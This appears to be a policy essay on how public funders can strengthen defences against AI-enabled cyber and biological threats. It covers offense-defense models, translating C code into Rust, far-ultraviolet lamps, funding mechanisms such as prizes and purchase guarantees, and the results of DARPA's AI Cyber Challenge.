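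Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, answered it with a simple model of software flaws. A program has N flaws. An attacker's effort would find A of them and a defender's effort D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

S = min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N)) / N

Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a program with 100 flaws. If each finds 10, the attacker has nine usable flaws, because the two searches barely overlap. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the defender's coverage still has gaps, and helps the defender later, as those gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of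 ground invasions, where a thin defensive line leaves gaps and a dense one does not. They doubted that it holds for missile defence.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. AI tools may well lead both sides to the same flaws, as the duplicate reports to PHP and Linux suggest.

The model also treats every flaw that the defender finds as closed, which is much too kind to defenders in 2026. Suppose they close only a share p of what they find. With equal efforts of x on each side, the attacker then has

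S = x × (1 − p × x/N)

If p is one half or less, S never falls as x rises towards N, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker throughout. Maintainers had patched 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. That figure is too rough to use as p, but the calculation suggests that a funder who wants to shift the balance towards defenders should raise p, by funding repairs and their installation, before it funds more searching.

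Software can favour defenders who find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and a repair removes a flaw for good and can be copied at almost no cost. Attackers have the advantage when defenders don't do this work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any theoretical advantage for defenders depends on organisations investing in defence, which leading technology companies do but many others do not.

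*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a different model, which is less favourable to heavy spending. In it, attackers use AI to strengthen their attacks and to weaken the defender's AI. At first the defender has no AI to weaken, so it may get more from each unit of investment. As it invests more, attackers have more to weaken, and this advantage can shrink. The two models probably describe different kinds of defence. Attackers can learn to evade a program that detects suspicious behaviour, but they cannot bring back a flaw once a defender has removed it. If so, public money does more lasting good when spent on removing flaws than on detection.

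### Why parts of biology may favour attackers

A program has a limited number of flaws, so its defenders can hope to find most of them. But the number of pathogens that someone might modify or design is practically unlimited, so defenders who prepare for them one at a time will never cover them all. Cures can also be harder to find than poisons. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

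Defences also take longer to develop and deploy in biosecurity than in cybersecurity. The American programme Operation Warp Speed helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months, which IFP estimates was more than ten times the normal pace, but a software company can distribute a patch worldwide in an afternoon. IFP concludes that accelerating defence may be enough in cybersecurity, whereas parts of biosecurity also need restrictions, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA and which sequences they order.

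A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and AI models from mid-2025 did not clearly help novices acquire that skill in Active Site's trial. Some biological defences, such as good respirators and clean indoor air, work even against a virus that nobody has seen before. This gives funders a reason to prefer them to defences that work against only one pathogen.

### Tools that serve both sides

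Critics of defensive funding can object that tools built for defence can often be used for attack. A model that finds software flaws for a maintainer also finds them for a criminal, and a model that helps design vaccines may help design viruses. A public funder that pays for such tools could therefore subsidise the attacks it wants to prevent.

The objection is right that attackers can use these tools, but how much this matters depends on what they already have. If they can run a comparable search with a commercially available model, a public scanner adds little to their abilities. IFP cites a case where Google's search agent, Big Sleep, found a flaw that only attackers had known about in SQLite, a widely used piece of database software, and defenders fixed it before the attackers could use it. If a funder's tool would be clearly better than anything attackers have, publishing it is much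 harder to justify, and giving defenders earlier access becomes more attractive.

A funder can also choose which part of the work to pay for. Finding a flaw helps attackers and defenders equally, while writing and testing the repair mainly helps defenders. The AI Cyber Challenge, an American government contest, gave points for repairs as well as discoveries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends building AI systems that specialise in defensive uses. Such systems can still help attackers, because a published repair shows where the flaw was, as PHP's did. The subtraction in B should include the resulting harm to people who install the repair late.

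Some defences are of little use to attackers. It is hard to see how anyone would attack a hospital with a safer version of the software library it uses to read images, or with a lamp that disinfects the air. All else being equal, such defences deserve funding ahead of a better vulnerability scanner, which attackers could also use.

### Translating old C code into Rust

C, a programming language from the early 1970s, still underlies most operating systems and many open-source libraries. It does not stop a program from writing outside the memory reserved for a piece of data. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) illustrates this with a short program that checks a password. The program reserves eight bytes for the user's entry and stores a marker for "correct password" close by. A longer entry can overwrite the marker, and the program then lets the user in. About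 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome involve memory-handling errors. Rust, a newer language of comparable speed, prevents these errors because its compiler rejects unsafe code unless the programmer explicitly marks it as an exception.

Wallach manages TRACTOR, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that pays six teams to automate the translation. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the result should match what a skilled Rust developer would write. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), one of the Launch Sequence proposals, would build on that research by spending about $100 million over five years on a non-profit that would translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030 and persuade people to use the result. The American government would contribute $50–75 million and companies would pay much of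 the rest.

**Attackers and defenders.** Translating C code into a memory-safe language helps defenders more than attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, it closes memory flaws that nobody has found yet, so defenders gain coverage without searching, and maintainers have no reports to sort. Attackers may find flaws in C code that is still in use by comparing the old and new versions, but they can already search that code with strong models.

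**Would it exist anyway?** Much of this translation work would happen without public money. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), a blogger's round-up, reports that AI agents moved the 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days, and that GitHub moved more than 800,000 lines in three months. Neither project started from C, but they show how quickly an owner who wants a large translation can now get one. Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu, and UK Research and Innovation are jointly funding research on translating Ubuntu's security tools, according to ETN's *Tekoäly muuntaa Ubuntun koodin Rustiksi*.

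The Great Refactor is aimed at small libraries that have no such owner, but somebody may still rewrite one. Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a library for reading GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version ran as fast as the old one, though the translation still needed human oversight. A funder should therefore first ask whether any company that depends on a library plans to rewrite it. The best candidates for funding are libraries that many organisations each depend on a little.

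**Timing.** AI-assisted attacks on software have already begun, so translation is already late, but each translated library helps from the time it is finished. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a talk from Google's memory-safety team, Rebert (2026) offered 2060 as a possible date for solving the problem at the ordinary pace, and 2035 if AI speeds up the work ten to a hundred times. Both dates are guesses, but they suggest that a 2030 target is realistic only for a selection of libraries. A five-year project that begins in 2027 would miss that target.

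Translating code is no longer the expensive part. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by hand, or $1,000 a line. The Great Refactor budgets $1 a line. Arvinte and Cornelius's team at Intel used an AI model to translate about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for managing versions of code (*IDEAS for TRACTOR*, 2026). The work cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or roughly $2,500 in total, which is about two cents a line.

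The output compiled and contained no unsafe code, but it did not work properly, and some commands crashed immediately. The team had withheld the existing tests to see how hard the repairs would be. With eight hours of work and another $6.50 of AI use, a developer got the library to complete its benchmark script and one command to reproduce the original's output exactly. The team also compared two AI models on 80 smaller test projects, giving them feedback from expert-written tests. The models translated 70 and 75 of the projects well enough to pass every test.

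These results are encouraging, but the team was reporting on its own tool. Passing tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because old libraries often have poor tests and programs that depend on them may rely on undocumented behaviour. Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that two versions are equivalent than to translate the code. Maintainers will want that evidence before abandoning code that has worked for twenty years, and some of them don't know Rust.

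Ubuntu's experience supports their caution. Canonical replaced the system's basic file commands with Rust versions written by volunteers, and hired the security firm Zellic to examine them. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic found 113 issues, 44 of which received public vulnerability numbers. According to the project's maintainers, cited in heise online's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0*, none of the 44 was a classic memory error. Many arose because a program checked a file shortly before using it, which gave an attacker time to swap the file. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, notes that Canonical therefore kept the old commands for copying, moving and deleting files in its April release. It switched to the Rust versions of these in October. Using Rust removed one large class of flaw, but the rewrite introduced others that developers had probably fixed in the old code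 over decades of use.

IFP estimates the benefit at about $2 billion, assuming that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that a repair costs $3,000 and that 70% of flaws involve memory. Each memory flaw that the project removes then saves $24,000 in expected damage and $3,000 in repairs. A benefit of $2 billion would therefore require about 74,000 such flaws in the 100 million lines, or one in every 1,350 lines. That may be too many for mature libraries, since Rebert notes that flaws have a half-life and old code tends to contain fewer of them. The 0.5% exploitation rate looks reasonable, since VulnCheck counted two exploited vulnerabilities out of 442. The benefit per flaw could be higher than IFP assumes, because a single flaw in a popular library can cause far more than $4.8 million of damage.

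If the $2 billion is roughly right, the project breaks even when a × t × u reaches 5%. It would do so if half the work were additional, the code arrived on time, and a tenth of the benefit survived slow adoption. That is a low bar, so the project could be worth funding even if the estimate is quite optimistic. This does not necessarily justify paying for 100 million lines at once. A first grant for a few dozen neglected libraries, spent mostly on proving equivalence and helping maintainers, would show how many users switch.

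### Far-ultraviolet light

Hospitals have used ultraviolet lamps against germs for decades, but the usual wavelength, 254 nanometres, can injure skin and eyes. Far-ultraviolet lamps emit light at about 222 nanometres, which also inactivates viruses and bacteria. The dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of this light before it reaches living cells, so the lamps could run while people are in the room.

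The laboratory results are strong. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps cut the airborne level by 98%, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. Manuela Buonanno and colleagues (2024) tested four lamps in a room where staff were cleaning mouse cages and measured 99.8% less infectious mouse norovirus in the air. Neither experiment measured whether the lamps reduce illness in people, which also depends on how much infection happens at close range or in places without lamps.

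Few technologies favour defenders as clearly as the lamps do. They have no obvious use in an attack, and they work even when nobody knows which pathogen is in the air. An attacker could choose a pathogen that doesn't spread through the air, but that would rule out many of the most dangerous ones.

Companies already sell the lamps, and an employer who installs them may save on sick leave. But private buyers will probably install too few, because much of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building, such as the families workers would otherwise infect at home. Companies will fund even less of the research needed on long-term safety and real-world effect, since every manufacturer benefits from a good independent trial whether or not it helped pay for it. Public money should therefore go to trials and safety standards before it goes to the lamps.

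The main weakness of far-ultraviolet light is timing. IFP supports it but expects deployment to be slow compared with the worst pandemics. Manufacturers have to make the lamps, and building owners have to install them and check the doses, which few will do for a threat that may never come. But unlike a vaccine, the lamps can go up before anyone has identified the pathogen, and they would recover part of their cost each winter by reducing ordinary infections.

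A simple calculation shows how much coverage matters. Suppose each infected person infects R others, a share c of those infections happens in rooms with lamps, and the lamps prevent a share e of infections in those rooms. The outbreak shrinks if

R × (1 − c × e) < 1

If half of infections occur in rooms with lamps and the lamps prevent 80% of those, R falls by 40%. That would reduce an R of 1.5 to 0.9 and end the outbreak, but an R of 3 would fall only to 1.8. In the second case, the lamps would slow the spread and give vaccines and other measures more time to take effect, and a funder should value them for that delay.

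Safety may limit the lamps' use as much as cost does. Zhe Peng and colleagues (2023) found that the lamps produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, so using them in poorly ventilated rooms requires care. There is still little evidence on the effects of years of daily exposure, especially on the eyes. The proposal passes the test on attackers more easily than C translation does, but u is much less certain. Spending a few million dollars on large trials in schools or care homes would reduce that uncertainty before a government commits to installing the lamps in buildings.

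### When waiting is better

AI will soon make some defences much cheaper, and a funder who buys early may pay ten times too much. IFP's example is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Doing this for all the software in critical infrastructure would have been enormously expensive in 2025, so IFP advised governments to track AI models' progress and prepare to move quickly when the price falls.

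Waiting a year makes sense if the saving is larger than the value of the protection lost in the meantime. Suppose a $100 million translation project would cost $60 million next year. If it would prevent $200 million of damage a year, the funder should start now. If it would prevent only $20 million because few people would install the result, the funder should wait, and could use the year to work on adoption. Better models may also produce translations with fewer mistakes. But the same models help attackers, which increases the damage from each year without protection.

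The calculation assumes that the funder can start promptly when the time comes, and public bodies usually can't. Wallach had the idea for TRACTOR in December 2022, DARPA announced it in July 2024, and the teams began in June 2025. In those two and a half years, general-purpose models improved so much that he asked in his talk whether the programme was still necessary. He answered that evidence of equivalence between the original and translated code is still needed.

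A sensible rule is to delay work that AI is making cheaper and start early on work that AI can't speed up much. For C code, the funder can postpone bulk translation while it chooses libraries, recruits maintainers and changes purchasing rules so that agencies can accept the new versions. IFP expects slow government procurement to hold up such code, and the funder can fix that without waiting for a new model. Waiting helps much less with far-ultraviolet light, because AI may improve the design of a lamp but can't shorten five years of eye examinations.

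### Checking the portfolio for gaps

Defences that each pass the tests may still make a poor collection if they all do the same job. Bengio and colleagues sort the measures that make a society resilient by four functions: to resist a shock by making it less likely or less severe beforehand, to absorb it by keeping essential services running, to recover normal service afterwards, and to adapt so that the next shock does less damage. One measure can serve more than one function. Applied to the threats that matter here, the functions give a grid that a funder can fill in with its own grants:

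| | Cyberattack | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Repairs; safer versions of old libraries | Screening of DNA orders |
| Absorb | Shields for unpatched systems; paper procedures in hospitals | Respirators for essential workers; far-ultraviolet lamps |
| Recover | Tested backups; emergency repair teams | Treatments and vaccines |
| Adapt | Purchasing rules that favour memory-safe software | Building standards for indoor air |

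The Launch Sequence shows how easily a collection of proposals becomes lopsided. Six of its seven security proposals belong in the first row. They would use AI to find and fix flaws, translate old code, prove software correct, protect AI companies from theft by foreign states, test models for hidden malicious behaviour and verify how people use AI hardware. The seventh would detect new pathogens through genetic sequencing, giving a society more time to absorb an outbreak. None is mainly about recovery. That may be reasonable for a think tank looking for new technical projects, but a government that funded only this list would have little to offer a hospital whose systems were already down.

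An empty cell isn't enough to justify a grant, because another agency or a private insurer may already cover it. A funder also shouldn't divide its money equally between the rows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little evidence on how well most measures work against AI-enabled harms. Backups and emergency procedures are at least cheap to test, since a hospital can switch off a system for an afternoon and see whether its staff can still treat patients.

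## Choosing between grants, contracts, prizes and purchase guarantees

After choosing a defence, a public funder has to decide whether to pay a team to try or pay only if the team succeeds. The choice affects who takes part and how hard they work. In the mid-2000s NASA gave Kistler Aerospace a contract to carry supplies to the International Space Station, then withdrew it after legal and procurement problems. NASA replaced it with an open competition that paid companies fixed sums as they reached agreed milestones. SpaceX, then a newcomer, developed its spacecraft with that money.

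Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, use this case to argue that the form of funding can matter as much as the amount. The American government spends about $150 billion a year on research and development. They list 15 mechanisms it can use, and warn that agencies tend to stay with the ones they know. Five of these cover most of what a funder of shared defences would consider:

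| | What triggers payment | Who bears the loss if the work fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A promising proposal or researcher | Funder | Little pressure to finish |
| Research contract | Agreed work | Mostly the funder | Funder has to pick the right team |
| Prize | Meeting a target or beating rivals | Team | Team has to finance itself |
| Tax credit | Any eligible research spending | Company and taxpayer | Funder cannot steer the work |
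| Procurement | Delivery of a product | Mostly the supplier | Buyer has to know what it wants |

A purchase guarantee is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough quantities. Tax credits suit shared defences badly because the company chooses what to research. An AI company could claim the same credit for making its model better at attacking software as for making it better at repairing it.

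### What the funder knows

Clancy and colleagues first ask whether the funder can describe the work, specify success and identify the best teams in advance. The more of this the funder knows, the more it can write into a contract and the more control it has over the result.

Some goals are too vague for a funder to specify the work. A funder that wants to "improve understanding of aging" can't list the experiments to run. It can give capable researchers long grants and let them choose the experiments, or employ them itself. If it doesn't know who is capable either, it can train people and build up the field, or offer tax credits.

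A funder may be able to describe the work but not define success. The paper's example is AI safety, where a policymaker may know that AI systems are risky but have no test that would prove one safe. The funder then has to pay for attempts, through research contracts or a managed programme like DARPA's, where managers can move money between approaches as results come in. If the funder can't tell which teams are good, it can still offer a prize to whoever does best.

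Paying for attempts creates moral hazard, where people take less care or make less effort because somebody else bears the cost of failure. Suppose another month of work would cost a team $100,000 and raise its chance of success from 50% to 55%. A team competing for a $4 million prize would do the work because it adds $200,000 to the team's expected winnings, while a team with a fixed grant would gain little from it except reputation.

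A funder that pays for results has to define them precisely. Otherwise it creates a hold-up problem, in which the team spends its own money first and the funder can then avoid paying by claiming that the result falls short. Teams that expect this will invest less or stay away. "Work to improve pandemic preparedness" is specific enough for a research grant, but a prize needs something closer to "a universal vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two coronavirus genera".

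Even a precise target can fail if the technology is not ready. A 2007 US law required fuel suppliers to blend rising amounts of biofuel into their fuel. Corn ethanol producers, who already had a mature process, met the required volumes through 2022. Producers of cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants, still needed scientific and engineering advances, and they fell so far short that the Environmental Protection Agency repeatedly cut the requirement. Guaranteed demand led companies to build factories where the process already worked, but it did not produce the missing science. The cuts may have made matters worse by giving investors less reason to trust later targets.

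Applicants know more about their own abilities than the funder does. Weak teams can write confident proposals, and a funder who can't tell them from strong teams may fund the wrong ones. Economists call this adverse selection. A prize reduces it because teams must spend their own money to compete and are paid only if they win. If entering costs $1 million and the prize is $4 million, a team with a 50% chance of winning has expected winnings of $2 million and enters, while a team with a 10% chance has expected winnings of $400,000 and stays out. Both would have applied for a grant. The screening only works if teams judge their own chances reasonably well, and many probably don't.

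When a funder can identify good teams from their track records or through expert reviewers, it usually does better to hire them directly than to offer a prize. It avoids paying several teams to do the same job and compensating each for the risk of losing. It can also get the teams to share what they learn, which rivals for a prize have good reason not to do.

### Financing, spillovers and politics

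The answers to these questions usually leave several mechanisms, which Clancy and colleagues narrow down further by looking at who can afford to take part. Companies and universities pay more for capital than governments do, and the difference compounds the longer they wait for payment. A team that spends $1 million today and is paid in five years needs $1.76 million to break even if its capital costs 12% a year. If it also has an even chance of failing, the prize must be at least $3.5 million. A government that borrows at 4% and pays at the start would spend about $2.4 million per success, including interest. The prize therefore costs the funder about $1.1 million more in return for a stronger incentive, and may still exclude good teams that can't raise the money. Milestone payments reduce this problem by paying teams as they complete each stage, and loans reduce it by passing on the government's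 lower borrowing cost.

Spillovers are another reason to pay in stages. Suppose a laboratory works out how to detect an unfamiliar virus in sewage and publishes the method, and a company then uses it to build the first working detector. A prize for the detector would go entirely to the company. The laboratory would have no reason to publish, or perhaps even to start, unless it could patent the method or somebody paid for that step.

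A funder that backs many teams may get less variety than it expects, because teams that build on the same AI model can all miss the same flaw. The funder may therefore have to choose teams with different approaches, which an open prize doesn't allow.

The choice also depends on what other funders support. A prize adds little if companies already pay for the same result, as they now do for finding software flaws. But a grant for early research and a purchase guarantee for the finished product can work well together.

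Law and politics may rule out an otherwise suitable mechanism. Many American agencies had no authority to run prize competitions until Congress granted it in 2010. Their budgets also tend to expire before a purchase guarantee would pay out, so another organisation may need to hold the money. A prize that nobody has won yet can look inactive, even when a dozen teams are working towards it. Work involving dangerous information may have to stay with government laboratories or vetted contractors.

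Nobody has yet tested whether funders who follow this framework get better results, and Clancy and colleagues list that as future work. Some of them work for the Market Shaping Accelerator, which promotes payment for results, but the paper recommends ordinary grants and contracts in many cases. For simplicity, the framework treats the answers to its questions as yes or no. It also assumes that the defence deserves public money and gives no advice on how much to spend.

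### Four defences

The three questions lead to different mechanisms for four defences a funder might consider. The answers are judgements, and a funder with better information could reasonably change some of them.

| Defence | Can the funder describe the work? | Can it specify success? | Can it identify the best teams? | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for detecting unknown pathogens | Yes | Only partly | Yes | Managed research programme or research contracts |
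| Tool that repairs a defined class of software flaw | Yes | Yes | No | Prize, with milestone payments |
| Maintenance of a widely used code library | Only in general | No | Yes | Multi-year grants to named maintainers |
| Existing respirator that needs larger-scale production | Yes | Yes | Yes | Procurement contract, with loans for factories |

A method for detecting unknown viruses in sewage is hard to test. A funder can check whether a laboratory finds a familiar virus, but that doesn't prove the laboratory would find one that nobody has seen. Research contracts let the funder and the laboratories work out a good test during the research. If they find one, perhaps by hiding harmless artificial sequences in samples, the funder could offer a prize for the next stage.

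The framework concerns innovation, so it is an awkward fit for code maintenance, which is mostly routine. Nobody knows which flaws will turn up next year, so a funder can't list the repairs it wants, but it usually knows who the maintainers are. It can give a grant to a person or a team whether or not it can describe the work precisely, which makes a grant a fairly safe choice. A prize would be odd because maintenance never ends.

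Factories already make respirators and the funder knows what it wants, as with corn ethanol. If the government is the main buyer, it can order them and write its own requirements into the contract. If hospitals and employers will buy most of them, a subsidy for each unit may be cheaper for the government because private buyers pay part of the cost.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

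The organisers copied real projects, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in the copies. According to *SoK*, a study by contestants and organisers (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), most of these flaws were new variations on old ones, so that AI models could not have memorised the answers. In the final, the systems worked alone for about 143 hours.

A working repair earned three to six points and an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two, with more for faster work. Systems could also earn up to one point for judging whether another tool's warning was correct. Linking the evidence for one flaw into a single report could earn up to seven points, but a wrong link could lose as many. The organisers chose these weights to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

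They also reduced a team's score on each challenge if many of its submissions there were wrong. If r is the share that was correct, the reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit the multiplier

1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team with 90% accuracy lost almost none of its score, a team with 50% lost 6%, and a team with 40% lost 13%. Though small, these penalties moved the security company Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

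The results improved sharply between the two rounds, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and its earlier announcement, DARPA (2024):

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found, as first announced | 1 | 18 |

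The seven systems together repaired 68% of the 63 flaws planted in the final, or 80% of those they found. Older reports give lower shares because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the figure. Some of the improvement over the semifinal came from changes in the contest. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for repairing it. The organisers dropped that rule because it penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. They also gave teams more freedom and much larger budgets, and held three unscored practice rounds.

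The count of real flaws varies with who counted and when. Zhang and colleagues report 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers reproduced all 27 candidate issues, but that some did not matter for security. For example, the maintainers of the Apache POI library tell users to expect errors when it processes documents, so they don't treat such an error as a vulnerability.

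### What the contest cost

The prizes totalled $29.5 million, most of it awarded before the final. Seven small businesses received $1 million each before the semifinal, and the seven finalists received $2 million each after it. The remaining $8.5 million was awarded at the final, according to DARPA, with $4 million going to the winner, Team Atlanta, $3 million to Trail of Bits and $1.5 million to Theori.

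That early money dealt with the financing problem, since a small company would struggle to pay engineers for two years on the chance of winning. Trail of Bits, one of the seven small businesses, might have entered anyway, but a contest that paid only the three winners would probably have favoured teams with salaried staff, such as Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, two Korean universities and Samsung Research.

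Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per finalist, and Microsoft provided cloud credits for the semifinal. In the final, each of the seven teams could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models. Of the $945,000 allowed in total, they spent only about $359,000, including $82,000 on models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. About 94% of the model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the seven teams' systems were less independent of one another than they might seem.

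DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of $152 per task. A task here means any successful submission, including a judgement on somebody else's warning, and several teams often solved the same problem. The teams patched 43 planted flaws, so the $359,000 works out at about $8,300 per patched flaw, before prizes and engineers' time. That is still cheap for a repair to important software, but a maintainer who budgets $152 per flaw will have too little money.

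A grant panel would probably have funded Team Atlanta, given the institutions behind it. It might well have rejected FuzzingBrain, one of the smallest teams, which let AI write more than 90% of its code and came fourth.

### How the test differed from real use

Zhang and colleagues found that stability explained most of the difference in scores. One Wireshark challenge produced about a terabyte of files, which probably helped make both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems fail partway through the final. Another team's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, and its system never recovered. The researchers estimate that a system using only standard techniques could have placed in the top three if it had run reliably.

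The contest was right to reward reliability, because it is useful in practice. But the organisers also gave every team a budget that few maintainers could match, so teams had little reason to build systems that run on one computer. The organisers left five challenges unscored because the software lacked the test programs the systems needed, and much real software lacks them too.

Some patches also pass every automatic test but are still wrong. In the final, about 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were incorrect. When Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI agents on the same flaws, between 38% and 46% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but put the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Automatic checks would have caught this only if someone had thought to test for it, so experts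 had to read the patches.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that after the contest the teams had to adapt their systems to accept a wider range of software and to produce reports a person could read, where the contest had needed only data for a scoring program. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine medical devices, because these often come without source code.

### What happened to the winning systems

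Finalists had to release their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others followed. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, reports that finalists could also get support in turning their work into products. Anyone could download the code, but running it was much harder.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems more than half a year later and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for a Microsoft cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's winning system needed over 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also written its own software for tracking costs and testing patches, and it was hard to combine the best searcher from one system with the best repairer from another.

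The researchers, who include members of Team Atlanta, built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers. They moved the winning system onto it and found ten new bugs in eight projects. OpenSSF took in the framework in April 2026. By then, Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026).

The original systems have fared worse. In the conference talk *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) described the seven as "largely unmaintained", with two archived, three showing no activity and two active. Some teams carried their ideas into newer tools, so less was wasted than this suggests. But a hospital that downloaded an inactive system would have to fix it alone.

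DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million in prizes to encourage teams to apply the systems to important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability. The remaining $570,000 went unclaimed. It could have paid for upkeep, but the agencies had offered it for new results.

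The teams are still the main users of their own systems. Theori sells its system, Xint, to businesses, but told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed up fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some of the operators it approached trusted their own staff to find flaws, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has worked with the American health department on medical devices and with OpenAI on Patch the Planet.

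FuzzingBrain has the clearest record of repairs. According to its own *Impact at a Glance*, it has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest, and maintainers have patched 36 of them (58%), compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. The figures aren't directly comparable, because FuzzingBrain sent each project an average of two or three reports and Anthropic sent more than seven. But they fit the view that maintainers can handle a few well-prepared reports much better than a large number.

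### Comparison with newer models

General-purpose AI tools have caught up with the contest systems on at least part of the task. In February 2026 the winners tested ten combinations of coding tools and models on the final's 63 planted flaws and checked all 630 patches by hand. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination correctly repaired about 45 flaws. A similar tool with a model from early 2025 had repaired 33, and the seven contest systems combined had repaired 43.

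The newer tools had an easier job than the contest systems, which had to find the flaws first. The researchers gave the newer tools an input that triggered each flaw, the resulting crash log and three attempts. Still, within six months, a tool that anyone could rent matched the combined repairs of seven purpose-built systems. About a fifth of the best tool's patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The team then had a model choose between patches from several tools. This generally did at least as well as the best single tool, and three tools were enough.

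Models have improved greatly since February. In August the security company TrendAI (2026) announced that a system combining seven models had achieved a 97% success rate on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. CyberGym mainly tests whether a system can reproduce these vulnerabilities, so the score is little evidence of how well it can repair them.

The contest systems may still be cheaper to run. A Trail of Bits director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching a large program with Claude and get little useful information. Trail of Bits maintains a rival tool, and users are partly responsible for wasteful searches, but a small hospital would want to know the price before starting.

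This rapid progress makes it hard to say how much the $29.5 million achieved. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing only eight months after the final, so strong flaw-finding tools would have arrived soon anyway. The contest probably helped more with repairing flaws, which companies have neglected, and it produced a public framework and a set of test problems that researchers still use. In 2023 DARPA could not have known how quickly general-purpose models would improve.

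A new prize should pay only for patches that experts accept after reading them, including patches to software without good tests. Experts are expensive, but two of them checked the patches from each simpler agent in one person-week. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with tight computing limits, which would push teams to build something a volunteer could run.

The funder should also decide before the contest who will maintain the winning tool. If DARPA had held back a tenth of its prize money, it could have paid five engineers $200,000 a year for almost three years. The smaller prizes might have attracted fewer entrants. But the top prize would still have been $3.6 million, and it seems very unlikely that Team Atlanta would have stayed out because it was $400,000 smaller.

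## Designing a guaranteed purchase: lessons from vaccines and biodefence

DARPA's contest paid for working systems, and most of them fell out of use once the prize money was gone. A funder that needs 100,000 respirators, or 200 million doses of vaccine a year, has to pay for production as well as invention. An advance market commitment pays for both through a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise a set amount of it if it meets a stated standard. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments in a 2004 book, mainly for vaccines against diseases like malaria. Companies had little reason to develop these vaccines because most of the people who needed them were poor.

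### The terms of the promise

A funder might, for example, want a new kind of reusable respirator that no company makes yet. It first writes a standard, which might specify the share of fine particles the respirator must stop and the range of faces it must fit. It appoints a judge, independent of both the funder and the companies, to decide whether a product meets the standard. It then sets a quantity and the price the maker will receive for each unit. Hospitals and other buyers pay part of that price, and the funder pays the rest, called the top-up. In return, the maker accepts a price cap, which requires it to keep supplying respirators at close to the cost of making them after the subsidised quantity runs out. Any company may compete, and the funder pays no top-up if nobody succeeds.

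The buyers' share saves public money, and *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes it as a market test for products that are still far from completion. A respirator could meet every requirement in the standard and still be so uncomfortable that nurses refuse to wear it. Hospitals that have to pay part of the price will not order it, and the funder then owes nothing.

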